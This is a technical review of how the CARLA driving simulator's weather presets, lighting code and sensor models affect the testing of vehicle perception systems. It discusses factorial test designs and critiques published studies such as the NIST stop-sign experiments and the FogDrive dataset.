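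The 22 presets make 231 possible pairs, but only eight pairs contain presets that differ in exactly one setting. Four pairs differ only in sun height, 45 versus 15 degrees (the clear, cloudy, medium-rain and hard-rain presets). Two differ only in puddles, and two only in cloud, such as WetNoon and WetCloudyNoon. No pair differs only in rain, wind, fog or darkness.

### Darkness with fog, and rain with wind

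Fog density is between 2 and 7 in every day and sunset preset and between 60 and 100 in every night preset. Over the 21 presets without dust, the correlation between night and fog density is 0.963, counting night as 1 and any other time as 0. The correlation between rain and wind is 0.997. Adding the dust storm barely changes the correlation between night and fog, to 0.964, but lowers the one between rain and wind to 0.837, because the storm has strong wind and no rain. The storm doesn't help much in separating the effects of wind and rain, though, since it also fills the air with dust.

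Suppose a detector misses 10% of cars by day and 30% in most of the night presets. Darkness might add 20 percentage points to the miss rate and fog nothing, or darkness might add nothing and fog might add points in proportion to its density, with 20 points at a density of 60. The two explanations predict the same result in six of the seven night presets and differ by at most 2.3 points in the day and sunset presets.

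They differ clearly only in HardRainNight, where the first predicts that the detector will miss 30% of cars and the second predicts 43%. But HardRainNight also has the most rain, wind, cloud and wetness of any night preset, so a 43% miss rate there could just as well be due to the rain as to the fog.

More images don't solve the problem cheaply. In a regression that contains only two factors with correlation r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

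1 / (1 − r²)

compared with uncorrelated factors. For night and fog, this is about 14, so the tester would need roughly 14 times as many images to estimate either effect equally well. For rain and wind, the factor is about 160. Even these figures are optimistic, because they ignore the other settings that change at the same time.

No preset shows fog in early morning light or with a low sun behind it. A detector could fail badly in daytime fog and still score well on all 22 presets.

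The night presets are also hard to compare with each other. ClearNight and CloudyNight share a fog density of 60, but the fog begins 75 metres from the camera in the first and 0.75 metres in the second, and its falloff differs. If a detector does worse in CloudyNight, the cause may be fog in front of nearby cars rather than the clouds.

Panwar and colleagues avoided this problem in *FogDrive* by setting the sun's height themselves. If they had used the ClearNight preset, their fog-free night scenes would have contained CARLA's fog before they added any.

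### Setting the values directly

Testers don't have to use CARLA's presets, so the faults described above are largely faults of the tests rather than of the simulator. In a few lines of Python, a tester can give each of the 14 settings its own value, and so combine a fog density of 60 with a noon sun, or hard rain with still air. A single script can also take ClearNoon and raise only the fog density, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, to produce 11 versions of the same scene that differ in one setting.

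Presets are still useful. Two research groups that both test in HardRainNoon can compare results without exchanging scripts, and a short list limits the number of tests. Testing every combination of the 14 settings at three levels each would take 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million, versions of every scene, so anyone who sets values directly has to choose a few settings to vary and explain the choice. Writing scripts is becoming less work, however. CARLA's current documentation includes 79 procedures that AI coding assistants can follow to run the simulator and write scenarios.

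That documentation also covers the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of complete driving systems. Any benchmark that uses the named weather presets also includes the correlations between their settings. Driving more routes makes the average score more precise but doesn't make it easier to separate the effects of darkness and fog.

### Time and weather in the Unreal Engine 5 version

CARLA 1.0 runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, and its code handles time of day and weather separately. According to CARLA's reference pages for this version, one function saves the sun's height and direction as a time preset, and another saves 11 other settings as a condition preset. A third function combines the two presets, neither of which includes dust.

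If a tester saved seven conditions and combined each with the same three times of day, the correlation between night and fog would be zero. Rain and wind would still have a correlation of 0.997 if the seven conditions kept their old values, because both settings belong to the condition preset. There would also be no daytime fog until someone saved a foggy condition. Separating time of day from conditions removes only the confounding between time of day and weather, and only for testers who use it, since fog and darkness are still correlated in the 22 named presets.

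Changing one setting can also change several things in the image. In CARLA's *Weather.cpp* (2026), the code that applies the settings to the scene, raising the cloud setting reduces direct sunlight. Full sun is about 100,000 lux. A cloud setting of 60 leaves about 41% of that light, and a setting of 100 leaves about 1%. The moon begins to fade in when the sun drops to 10 degrees above the horizon, and the street lights come on when the sun reaches 0.8 degrees.

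Most of this is realistic, since real clouds dim the sun and real street lights come on at dusk. But a tester who raises the cloud setting from 0 to 100 measures the effect of overcast weather as a whole. To learn whether a detector fails because of lost shadows or low light, the tester would have to change the brightness separately.

The lighting also takes time to adjust when a script changes the weather. According to comments in the code, the city map Town10 stayed lit as if by day for 24 seconds after a jump to night, with distant buildings the last to darken. The 2026 code cuts this to about 6 seconds of simulated time. A script that saves an image immediately after the change may record a mixture of the old and new lighting.

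Some settings did little or nothing in the Unreal Engine 5 version until the developers worked around the faults. According to CARLA's *Weather.h* (2026), without the code that now updates them, the sun, fog and atmosphere would stay as they were saved with the map, whatever weather the tester asked for. The developers also found that the engine read the start of the fog in centimetres instead of metres, so fog meant to begin 75 metres away would have begun 75 centimetres away. Wetness was divided by 100 twice, which turned a setting of 90 into 0.009.

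A detector tested on that version would have scored almost the same at a wetness of 0 and 90, and the tester could easily have reported that the detector copes well with wet roads. Comparing the two sets of images before running the detector would reveal such a fault in minutes.

### Settings without physical units

Some gaps remain even when a tester sets every value directly. The sun's angles are in degrees and the start of the fog is in metres, but CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* (2017) limits cloudiness and other settings to a range from 0 to 100 without giving a unit. A rain setting of 60 has no stated equivalent in millimetres per hour, and a fog density of 60 has no stated visibility. The 2026 code multiplies the fog setting by 0.001 and passes the result to Unreal's fog. According to a comment beside that code, even the maximum is too thin for the haze of heavy rain.

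A tester can work out the visibility by measuring it. The method is to place a black and a white board at a known distance d, measure the difference in brightness between them with and without fog, and call the ratio t. The fog law then gives

β = −ln(t)/d

If the boards keep 40% of their contrast at 50 metres, β is 0.92/50 = 0.018 per metre, and the visibility is about 165 metres. The camera's automatic exposure has to be off, and the pixel values have to be converted back to brightness first. CARLA's fog thins with height and can start some way from the camera, so one measurement cannot fully describe it.

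Panwar and colleagues added fog to finished clear-weather images. This method sets an exact visibility from the start, but it leaves sharp shadows in the picture, as it does with real photographs. CARLA renders its own fog as part of the scene, so the light and the fog can change together.

To save computation, CARLA creates raindrops only in a box around each camera that extends 40 metres ahead and 20 metres to either side. A car 80 metres ahead is therefore seen through only 40 metres of rain, whereas in a real downpour all 80 metres would dim it. The thin fog in HardRainNoon does little to make up the difference, so tests in CARLA's rain may overstate how well a camera would perform at long range on the road.

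### Sensors, roads and places the weather doesn't reach

The raindrops and the water on the lens appear only in camera images. CARLA's *Sensors reference* now lists 17 sensors, including LiDAR and radar, but the code reference shows no LiDAR or radar function that reads any of the 14 weather settings. Turning up the fog fades the camera image but leaves the LiDAR returns unchanged.

CARLA's fog degrades camera images but leaves LiDAR data unaffected. For testing a car that combines the two sensors, this is worse than having no fog at all. Real fog impairs LiDAR even more than cameras, but in CARLA a detector can make up for a poor image by relying on clear LiDAR data, so the test will make the combination look safer than it is. The tester has to add matching fog to the LiDAR data separately, as *FogDrive* does.

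No vehicle function reads the weather settings either, so a car brakes as well in hard rain as on a dry road unless the tester lowers the tyres' grip separately. This doesn't affect tests that only count detected objects, but in a test of the whole car, a pedestrian detected late may still survive because the simulated brakes work too well. Other simulators have tried to link weather to vehicle physics. monoDrive's *Weather*, the guide to another driving simulator built on Unreal, describes weather that has both visual and physical effects.

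None of the 14 settings produces snow, and no combination of rain, fog and cloud imitates white ground or buried lane markings. Users can add their own materials and props, according to the front page of the CARLA 1.0 documentation, so a team could build a snowy street by hand. It would also have to create the falling snow, and could not vary the snow's depth as easily as the fog's density.

The last limit is the supply of places. It may be the most serious, because in the 2017 benchmark a new town lowered the driving systems' performance far more than new weather did. Users can now import their own vehicles and edit road networks in a separate program, RoadRunner, but each new place takes work. *CosFly* (2026), a dataset of about 100,000 simulated images for drones that follow people, mainly uses the map Town10HD_Opt because it was the most detailed of the towns that come with CARLA. A test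 on that map can cover every combination of sun, rain and fog and still show the detector the same few streets.

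## Experiments that vary weather and light step by step in CARLA

Testers who set CARLA's values directly instead of using presets still have to choose which combinations to run, because even a modest list of settings produces too many to render. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, ran every combination of a few coarse levels. FogDrive varied only the fog in otherwise identical scenes, which isolated the effect of fog more clearly but did not test other conditions.

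### Main effects and interactions

The smallest factorial design has two factors with two levels each. For example, a tester could render the same streets by day and by night, each with and without fog, and measure a detector's recall in all four conditions.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Night | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Darkness alone lowers recall by 0.10 from its clear-day value of 0.90, and fog alone lowers it by 0.15. If the two losses added up, recall in night fog would be 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65, but the tester measures 0.40. The difference, −0.25, is the interaction. It equals fog's effect at night minus its effect by day, or −0.40 − (−0.15). Some textbooks halve this figure, so anyone comparing two studies should check which version each uses.

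The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. For fog, it is the mean of −0.15 by day and −0.40 at night, or −0.275. With an interaction this large, the main effect is a poor guide to the effect of fog at either time.

A tester who starts from a clear day and changes one factor at a time would run only three of the four conditions and miss the 0.40. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), a traffic simulation study, notes that this method is widely criticized when used alone, because it neglects joint effects. The study therefore adds Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a result into shares for each factor and each combination of factors.

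A factorial design also uses images efficiently. With 100 images in each of the four conditions, all 400 help to estimate both the effect of fog and the effect of darkness. The interaction needs more data, because its estimate combines the errors of four separate measurements. With 25 cars per condition, its standard error in this example would be about 0.16, so an estimate of −0.25 could easily be chance. With 400 cars per condition, the standard error would be about 0.04. Paired scenes reduce the error further, because a car that is half hidden behind a van is equally hidden in all four versions.

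### What it costs to test every combination

Testing every combination of k factors at three levels each requires 3ᵏ runs. At one minute per run, the 243 runs for five factors take about four hours. Testing all 14 of CARLA's weather settings this way in a single scene would require 4,782,969 runs and take about nine years.

A fractional design uses only a chosen subset of the runs in the full design. Suppose the tester adds rain to the invented example but can do only four runs instead of eight, and so makes it rain only on the clear day and the foggy night. Each factor is still present in half of the runs, and no two factors are correlated. Even if rain has no effect, recall averages (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65 with rain and (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775 without it. Rain therefore appears to lower recall by 0.125, although the whole difference comes from the interaction between fog and darkness.

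This is confounding, as in CARLA's presets, but here the tester knows which effects are mixed up and can run the other four combinations to separate them. Larger designs can also avoid the most serious confounding. For five factors at three levels, a well-chosen third of the full design (81 runs) keeps the main effects and two-factor interactions separate from one another, although a strong interaction among three or more factors would distort some estimates.

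Software testers often use covering arrays, which are short lists of runs that include every combination of levels for any two, three or four factors. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example that covers every pair of levels among four three-level factors in 10 runs, instead of the 81 in the full design. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90% of software failures. The same paper recommends testing detectors with covering arrays, along with random tests to catch failures that depend on more factors.

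That figure may not apply to detectors. A program usually either crashes or doesn't, so one run per combination can expose a fault. But a detector's recall declines gradually, and if a pair of levels appears in only one run, the tester cannot tell how much of the loss came from that pair rather than the run's other settings.

With space-filling samples, the tester spreads the runs evenly through the range of possible settings instead of placing them on a grid. The tester can then fit a smooth surface to the results, because slightly different amounts of fog usually produce similar scores. But few of the runs form pairs that differ in only one factor, and the runs can miss a small region of failure.

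Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. Instead of using CARLA, they added computed weather to photographs from KITTI, an early dataset of recorded drives. They ran three detectors on all 729 combinations of nine levels each of fog, low light and rain. They then tested how well a surface fitted to 64 of the results could predict whether a detector would reach a required score at other settings.

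They made 9,120 such predictions with each sampling method, over designs with one to three factors. Random sampling got 132 wrong, and a grid that starts coarse and becomes finer got 87 wrong. A method that chose each run from the results so far got 23 wrong, but that kind of search can still miss rare failures. In two trials where a detector failed at only six or 13 of the 729 settings, the search stopped without finding any of them.

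The full grids also showed an interaction between weather and the choice of detector. The required score was an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.65. At half-strength fog, which by their formula means a visibility of about 100 metres, and the lowest light, the results were:

| Detector | F1 in clear images | F1 in fog and low light |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 |
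| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 |

YOLO11s was the best of the three detectors in clear weather but the only one that failed the requirement on a foggy night, so a tester who ranked them on clear images would have picked the wrong one for those conditions. The margins are narrow, though, and YOLO11s met the requirement at more settings overall than either of the others.

### A stop sign in 972 scenarios

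*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a full factorial test carried out in CARLA at NIST. A simulated car drives straight towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors search its camera images for the sign: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and none on images from CARLA.

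The researchers varied five settings at three levels each. Cloud, rain and fog density were 0, 33 or 67 on CARLA's scales. The sun was 10 degrees below the horizon or 23 or 57 degrees above it, and in one of three compass directions. They combined these settings with four states of the sign: fully visible, slightly covered by an ambulance, more heavily covered by it, or hard to make out against a fire engine parked behind it. That gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Each fog level occurs in 324 of them, and each combination of fog level and sun height in 108, so fog and darkness are uncorrelated.

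In every scenario, each detector outputs its confidence that a stop sign is present. The researchers count any value below 0.20 as zero and average the five values. The average has to reach 0.75 while the car is still at least 25.55 metres from the sign, which they use as the car's stopping distance, and must not fall below 0.75 as the car gets closer.

This is a demanding test. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 for the group to pass. If two miss it, the group fails because its average cannot exceed 0.60. Even when the group fails, a car with the best of the five detectors might still have stopped in time.

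The group passed easily in clear weather with nothing in the way, which shows that detectors trained on photographs can recognise CARLA's stop sign. Many other scenarios also caused no problems. Fog density and sun height were the most influential weather settings. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog density rose from 0 to 67 in all four states of the sign, and its predictions varied most in the thickest fog with the sun at its lowest.

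That lowest sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the finding is about darkness rather than glare. Like CARLA's presets, this part of the study does not include a sun just above the horizon.

The evidence that fog and darkness act together comes from heatmaps of the standard deviation, one for each pair of weather settings. Standard deviation is an awkward measure for this because a detector that misses the sign every time has a standard deviation of zero. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point, warning that when detectors closely agree on a low confidence, they are all failing. The average confidence for each of the nine combinations of fog and sun height would show the interaction directly. These averages could be calculated from the 972 runs, but the paper has no table of them.

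### What the individual runs show

A second set of 1,056 scenarios used the full range of each setting and more ways to interfere with the view, including trees, bushes, graffiti and a sign with altered colours and texture. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failures from the two sets in detail. The last column gives the distance at which the average confidence reached 0.75 and stayed there.

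| Experiment | Sign | Cloud | Rain | Fog | Sun height | Confidence at 25.55 m | Reliable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Behind ambulance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23° | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| 325 | Behind ambulance | 0 | 67 | 0 | −10° | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | Behind ambulance | 33 | 67 | 0 | 23° | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Behind ambulance | 67 | 33 | 33 | −10° | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Behind tree | 100 | 100 | 57 | 10° | 0.70 | 8 m |
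| 438 | Altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | Altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | Altered | 0 | 0 | 71 | 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In Experiment 117, the ambulance covered part of the sign in clear daylight, and the detectors found almost nothing until the car was far too close to stop. Experiment 325 had the same ambulance at night in heavy rain, and the detectors became reliable about a metre later than in Experiment 117. At 30 mph the car covers a metre in less than a tenth of a second, so the ambulance explains nearly all of the delay.

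Night and rain may have made the detection less stable. In Experiment 325 the average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and then recovered. A car that had begun to brake might release the brakes during such a dip. The factorial design includes a scenario with the same weather and an uncovered sign, which would show whether night and rain are dangerous without the ambulance, but the paper doesn't give its result.

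The average confidence at the stopping distance was 0.70 in Experiment 156 and almost zero in Experiment 117, even though the weather was much worse in Experiment 156. A tree covered the sign in one experiment and an ambulance in the other, so the object covering the sign seems to have mattered more than the weather.

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the failure with the altered sign in Experiment 690 partly to severe sun glare, but they had placed the sun below the horizon, and confidence at the stopping distance was 0.40, the same as in bright daylight in Experiment 438. In Experiment 842, with thick fog and a low sun, it was 0.02. The researchers picked these eight runs because they went badly, so the runs illustrate ways of failing but cannot show how common each one is.

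### The dry stopping distance in wet weather

The stopping distance comes from a simple formula. A car travelling at s kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f between tyres and road, needs

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

metres to stop. At 30 mph, or 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the first term is 13.4 metres. On dry asphalt with f = 0.75, the second is 12.4 metres, for a total of about 25.8. The researchers use 25.55 in every simulated scenario, which is close enough. But for wet asphalt they calculate 50.7 metres with f = 0.25, and they don't apply that figure to the scenarios with rain, which make up 648 of the first 972.

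A rainy scenario therefore passes if the detectors recognise the sign at 30 metres, even though the car would slide past it according to the paper's formula. The curves don't show how many passes are wrong in this way, because the farthest distance the paper quotes from the simulated runs is 43.55 metres.

A friction coefficient of 0.25 is pessimistic for rain alone. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy roads, and at 0.6 the car would stop in 29 metres, only about three metres more than on a dry road. Experiments 325 and 330 would still be failures at any of these distances. The mistake affects the passes, so the study probably makes rain look safer than it is. Fog and darkness affect the detectors' confidence most. Rain might rank beside them if the study measured whether the car could stop, because it is the only one of the three that also lengthens the braking distance.

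Vassilev and colleagues regard testing every combination as a fundamental limitation, because it left no room for more factors or finer levels. Three levels of fog can show that a detector gets worse, but not where between 33 and 67 it begins to fail. They suggest that future work use random sampling or a search that concentrates on difficult conditions. They also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person standing in front of the sign, and saw late and unstable detections similar to those in the simulation. They did not vary the weather in either drive, so the results for fog and darkness come only from the simulation.

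### The same scenes with and without fog

The FogDrive dataset has fewer factors and finer control. Panwar and colleagues recorded 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in six CARLA towns, half by day and half by night, each in one clear and three foggy versions. Besides testing a YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images, they trained a separate detector for each fog level, and tried removing the fog by software before passing the image to the detector trained on clear scenes. These are the mAP scores, with the best result at 165 and 50 metres for the fog-removal software coming from a method called dark channel prior:

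| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, fog removed first | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

Fog alone accounts for the fall in the first column of scores. The score seems to fall faster as visibility shrinks, dropping by 0.102 between 165 and 100 metres and by 0.187 between 100 and 50. Measured against the attenuation coefficient β, though, the fall is fairly steady, at 0.06 to 0.09 for each additional 0.01 per metre. A detector can therefore appear to decline gradually or suddenly depending on whether the tester plots its score against β or visibility.

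Pairing also helps show whether a low score arises because fog hides the vehicles or because the detector has never learned what vehicles look like in fog. The two detectors scored 0.459 and 0.716 on identical images at a visibility of 100 metres. The vehicles were evidently still detectable, so most of the loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with fog.

Surprisingly, a detector can do as well in fog as in clear air. Panwar and colleagues point out that their labels stop at 100 metres, so no labelled vehicle disappears completely while visibility is at least that far. Fog also washes out the texture and colour of the background, which may simplify the picture for a detector trained on such images. They argue that the score drops at 50 metres of visibility because the detector can't make out vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away.

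The scores for each type of vehicle don't fit that last explanation well. For ordinary cars, the detector trained on the thickest fog scored 0.867, while the clear-weather detector scored 0.839 on clear images. The overall drop came from trucks, which fell from 0.498 to 0.400, and from large vehicles such as vans, which fell from 0.740 to 0.674. If the fog had hidden many distant cars, the score for cars should have fallen too. Either few labelled cars were that far away, or the detector found them anyway.

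Cars in thick fog are probably easier to detect in FogDrive than on a real road. In the thickest fog, a car 65 metres away keeps only 2% of its contrast. But FogDrive applies the fog formula to a finished image, which dims any camera noise along with the car, so the faint outline remains against a smooth background. A real camera adds noise to the light that arrives through the fog, and that noise could easily hide a 2% difference. The score of 0.647 is therefore probably better than the same training would achieve in real fog of that thickness.

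Small differences in the table also need caution. The test for each fog level uses 7,188 images from two cameras, or only about 18 scenes at roughly 200 frames per scene. Panwar and colleagues report one score for each detector and no repeated training runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The difference between 0.692 and 0.693 means nothing, and 0.716 may not be a real improvement either. The fall to 0.272 is far too large to be explained by chance variation or the small number of scenes.

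### Fog removal, mixed training and radar

The clear version of each scene also provides a reference for judging software that removes fog. Dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training data, recovered between 40% and 50% of the loss. A newer neural network, which Panwar and colleagues had fine-tuned on FogDrive, produced images much closer to the clear originals, but detection was no better than with the older method. In the lightest fog, the detector scored 0.609 with the network's images and 0.627 with the older method's, so a developer who chose by similarity to the clear scene would have picked the less useful software.

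In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues trained detectors that use LiDAR, or LiDAR and cameras together, on either a single fog level or a mixture. Training on mixed fog gave the best detection score in five of six comparisons, but often by only 0.01 or 0.02. For each test, they reported the score from whichever stage of training did best on that same test, which inflates the scores and makes such small differences unreliable. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) offers some evidence against training only on very heavy fog, since models trained on light or moderate fog sometimes did as well or better.

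In FogDrive, adding radar to a camera and a LiDAR raised mAP by 0.010 in light fog, 0.013 in moderate fog and 0.008 in dense fog. The gain is about the same each time, so there is no sign that radar helps more as the fog thickens. Such an interaction would be expected because fog barely affects radar.

Even the small overall gain may come from extra training rather than the radar. Panwar and colleagues first trained the system with camera and LiDAR, then added the radar and trained it further. They don't report giving the version without radar the same extra training, so the two versions may have differed in training even though the simulated scenes were perfectly matched. The radar also faced only forwards and covered just 43% of the labelled vehicles within range, which would limit any benefit.

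Researchers could also use FogDrive to test whether fog lowers perception scores more at night than by day, the interaction in the invented example. The published scores combine day and night, but researchers could calculate the drop from fog separately for the 333 day scenes and the 333 night scenes. The two drops can be compared even though the day and night scenes differ, because each scene has its own clear version. The result would still depend on a fog formula that is less reliable at night.

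### Earlier sweeps of fog, sun angle and time of day

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They put a real Toyota RAV4 on rollers and fed openpilot images from CARLA, so that it drove the car through a virtual street towards a stopped vehicle. They then replayed one recorded approach in the simulator, moving the virtual car along the same path each time and changing only the weather or the light.

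The fixed path matters because if a car brakes earlier, its camera records different images from then on. With the path held constant, any change in openpilot's output comes from the change in conditions. The researchers divided openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead by the true distance. A ratio above 1 means that openpilot overestimates the distance, which delays braking.

In 95 runs with increasing fog, the ratio hardly changed up to a fog setting of about 40 out of 100, and then got steadily worse. Beck and colleagues estimated that the real car would start to crash at settings above about 60. This estimate extrapolates a long way, because it relies on the relation between the ratio and the car's behaviour on the rollers, where the fog setting never exceeded 15. All 95 runs had CARLA's heaviest rain and the same ambulance ahead, so they don't show whether the threshold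 of 40 would be different in dry air or behind a dark car.

They then varied the height and direction of the sun in 333 clear-weather runs. Results were worst with the sun behind the car and to the right, when pillars beside the road cast shadows across it. CARLA's presets always put the sun in the same compass direction, so a test on this street using presets could have missed the problem.

Glare from straight ahead had the opposite effect and made openpilot estimate a shorter distance to the vehicle. In the tests on the rollers, this led to earlier braking and the widest safety margins of any condition. The researchers couldn't explain the effect. A system that underestimates distance may brake unnecessarily elsewhere, so the wider margins don't show that glare improves perception.

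*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset made in CARLA in which cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic vary. It has 4,250 sequences with constant conditions and 600 in which conditions change during the drive. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear days scored an mAP of 0.469 on other clear days, 0.413 in rain, 0.210 in fog and 0.154 at night.

Unlike FogDrive, SHIFT doesn't show the same scene in different weather. Each sequence with constant conditions has its own random starting position and traffic. Sun and colleagues spread the combinations of conditions evenly over the sequences, so differences between streets should largely average out, unlike in recorded data. But averaging takes many sequences, and it can't show whether fog made a model miss a particular cyclist.

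The 600 changing sequences can reveal effects that separate images cannot. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues let a network that classifies every pixel keep adjusting itself while day turned into night and back again. Its accuracy improved at night, but when daylight returned, its accuracy was lower than at the start. A test with one set of day images and one set of night images would have shown only the improvement. Such a sequence is less useful for measuring the effect of darkness alone, because the street scene also changes as the car drives on.

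### Datasets that are fixed once rendered

A dataset works like a list of presets for its users, even if its makers chose the conditions far more carefully. FogDrive comes with three visibility levels, although Panwar and colleagues could choose any level when they made it. Users can compute another level of camera fog, such as 75 metres of visibility, because the dataset includes the clear images and the distance to every pixel. They can't lower the sun, and they can't test the detection of pedestrians and cyclists because the scenes contain none. SHIFT's users can look for a foggy sequence on a similar street, but they can't thin the fog in a sequence they already have.

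Storage is one reason such lists stay short. FogDrive's clear camera images alone take up 611 gigabytes, and saving them in all 243 combinations of five settings at three levels each would take almost 150 terabytes. A simulator can produce any of those combinations on request from only the scene and a list of numbers. Vassilev and colleagues published their code, so another team could rerun Experiment 325 with the ambulance removed.

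## Experiments that change single scene elements or search for failures

In the stop-sign tests at NIST, an ambulance parked in front of the sign delayed detection far more than night and heavy rain did. In a simulator, testers can control such objects as well as the weather. They can turn a car around, repaint it, hide part of it or move the camera while keeping everything else the same. There are too many combinations to test them all, so researchers also use programs that search for scenes in which a system fails.

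### Rendering one object in many settings

Much of the method comes from research on everyday objects. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that renders an object in many poses and places and records when an image-recognition network misidentifies the object.

The tester gives 3DB the network to be tested, three-dimensional models of objects and a set of backgrounds. The tester can vary rotation, distance and surface texture before the program draws the scene, and can add effects such as blur to the finished picture. A search rule picks which combinations to draw, such as every point on a grid. The network labels each picture, and 3DB compares the label with the object's true class. It reports accuracy for each object, background and setting, and can show how accuracy depends on which part of the object faces the camera.

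Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a network trained to name the main object in a photograph. Its average accuracy was five times lower when objects were in front of a grey pier than when they were in a factory yard. It usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not in one sunlit mountain scene. Testing zoom or background alone would not have revealed this interaction. When the researchers gave eight objects the skins of animals such as zebras and crocodiles, the network got wrong 90% to 95% of the cases it had got right with the original surfaces.

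They also used the tool to investigate why accuracy for a coffee mug fell when the camera could see inside it. They suspected that the network had learned from photographs of full mugs, so they filled the simulated mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the camera positions, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee.

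However, something about the simulated mug and bowl made them hard for ResNet-18 to recognise even before any changes to the scene. In an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised the simulated mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for real photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84.0%.

### Rebuilding the simulated scenes in a real room

To find out whether the failures also occur outside the simulator, Leclerc and colleagues simulated a real studio room and real objects. For each object, they picked five simulated pictures that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled. They then used a phone app to line up the real object in the same position and photographed it.

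In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the simulated picture and the photograph or wrong on both. Half of the chosen simulated pictures were failures, so the results would have agreed about 50% of the time if those in simulation had no relation to those on photographs. At least 70% of the simulated failures must also have failed as photographs, since 85% agreement requires that many even if every correct picture stayed correct.

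Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to model. It may also be lower for cars and wet roads, which reflect a lot of light too. The check covered a single indoor room, so it did not test agreement in fog, in rain or for objects 80 metres away.

### Counting only what the network recognised at first

A low starting score makes it hard to compare two networks in simulation, because the one that does worse may be less robust or may just cope badly with simulated pictures. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) therefore count only the objects that a network recognises in an easy reference scene, and measure the share it still recognises after one change. If a network recognises 90 of 100 objects at full size and 63 of those 90 at half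 size, it scores 63/90, or 70%.

The dataset for these tests contains 272,000 images of 92 object models in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. Each of its five parts varies one thing: the object's rotation, its size, the camera's height, the camera's position around the object, or the position of another object that partly blocks the view.

One experiment compared two families of networks. ConvNeXt networks are convolutional and apply small filters across the image, while Swin networks are transformers and compare patches of the image with one another. The largest versions scored almost the same on real photographs, with 86.6% for ConvNeXt and 86.3% for Swin. On the simulated images, ConvNeXt scored 43.1% and Swin 36.3%.

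By the new score, ConvNeXt generally did better than Swin with unusual angles, and clearly better with small objects in three of the five pairs of networks. Swin did better when the blocking object was directly in front. Even the best network, the largest ConvNeXt, kept only about 73% of its correct answers when the camera looked straight down.

Two parts of the dataset show that a test can easily change more of a scene than it appears to. When the camera circles an object, both the visible side and the lighting change, because the light from a window may be behind the camera or behind the object. When the object turns in front of a fixed camera, the lighting stays the same. ConvNeXt's lead was smaller when the object turned, and Ruiz and colleagues infer that the model is also more robust to changes in lighting. But circling the object changes the background too, so lighting may not fully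 explain the difference.

The same score would suit a fog test in CARLA. A tester could count how many of the cars that a detector finds in a clear scene it still finds when the scene is foggy. This would exclude cars that the detector misses because they look artificial. The tester would have to count new false alarms separately.

### The same traffic through 14 sets of cameras

Car makers mount cameras in different places on different models. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, used paired scenes to measure how much this matters. CARLA's traffic program doesn't repeat itself exactly, so they recorded the movements of random traffic once and replayed them for each of 14 sets of cameras, or rigs. The dataset has 115 scenes of 30 seconds and 724,500 images from 105 cameras.

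The base rig has eight cameras, each with a 65-degree field of view. Five other rigs each change one thing: the cameras' directions, positions, field of view (90 degrees instead of 65), or number (six or ten instead of eight). An earlier CARLA dataset, described in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), compared only two vehicles' camera positions, so it couldn't separate the effects of these factors.

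Bader and colleagues trained detectors on one camera rig and tested them on others. Accuracy changed substantially, and the change correlated strongly with a measure that adds up the differences between rigs in camera position, direction, field of view and number of cameras. A car maker could therefore estimate which new rig would affect accuracy most before collecting any images with it.

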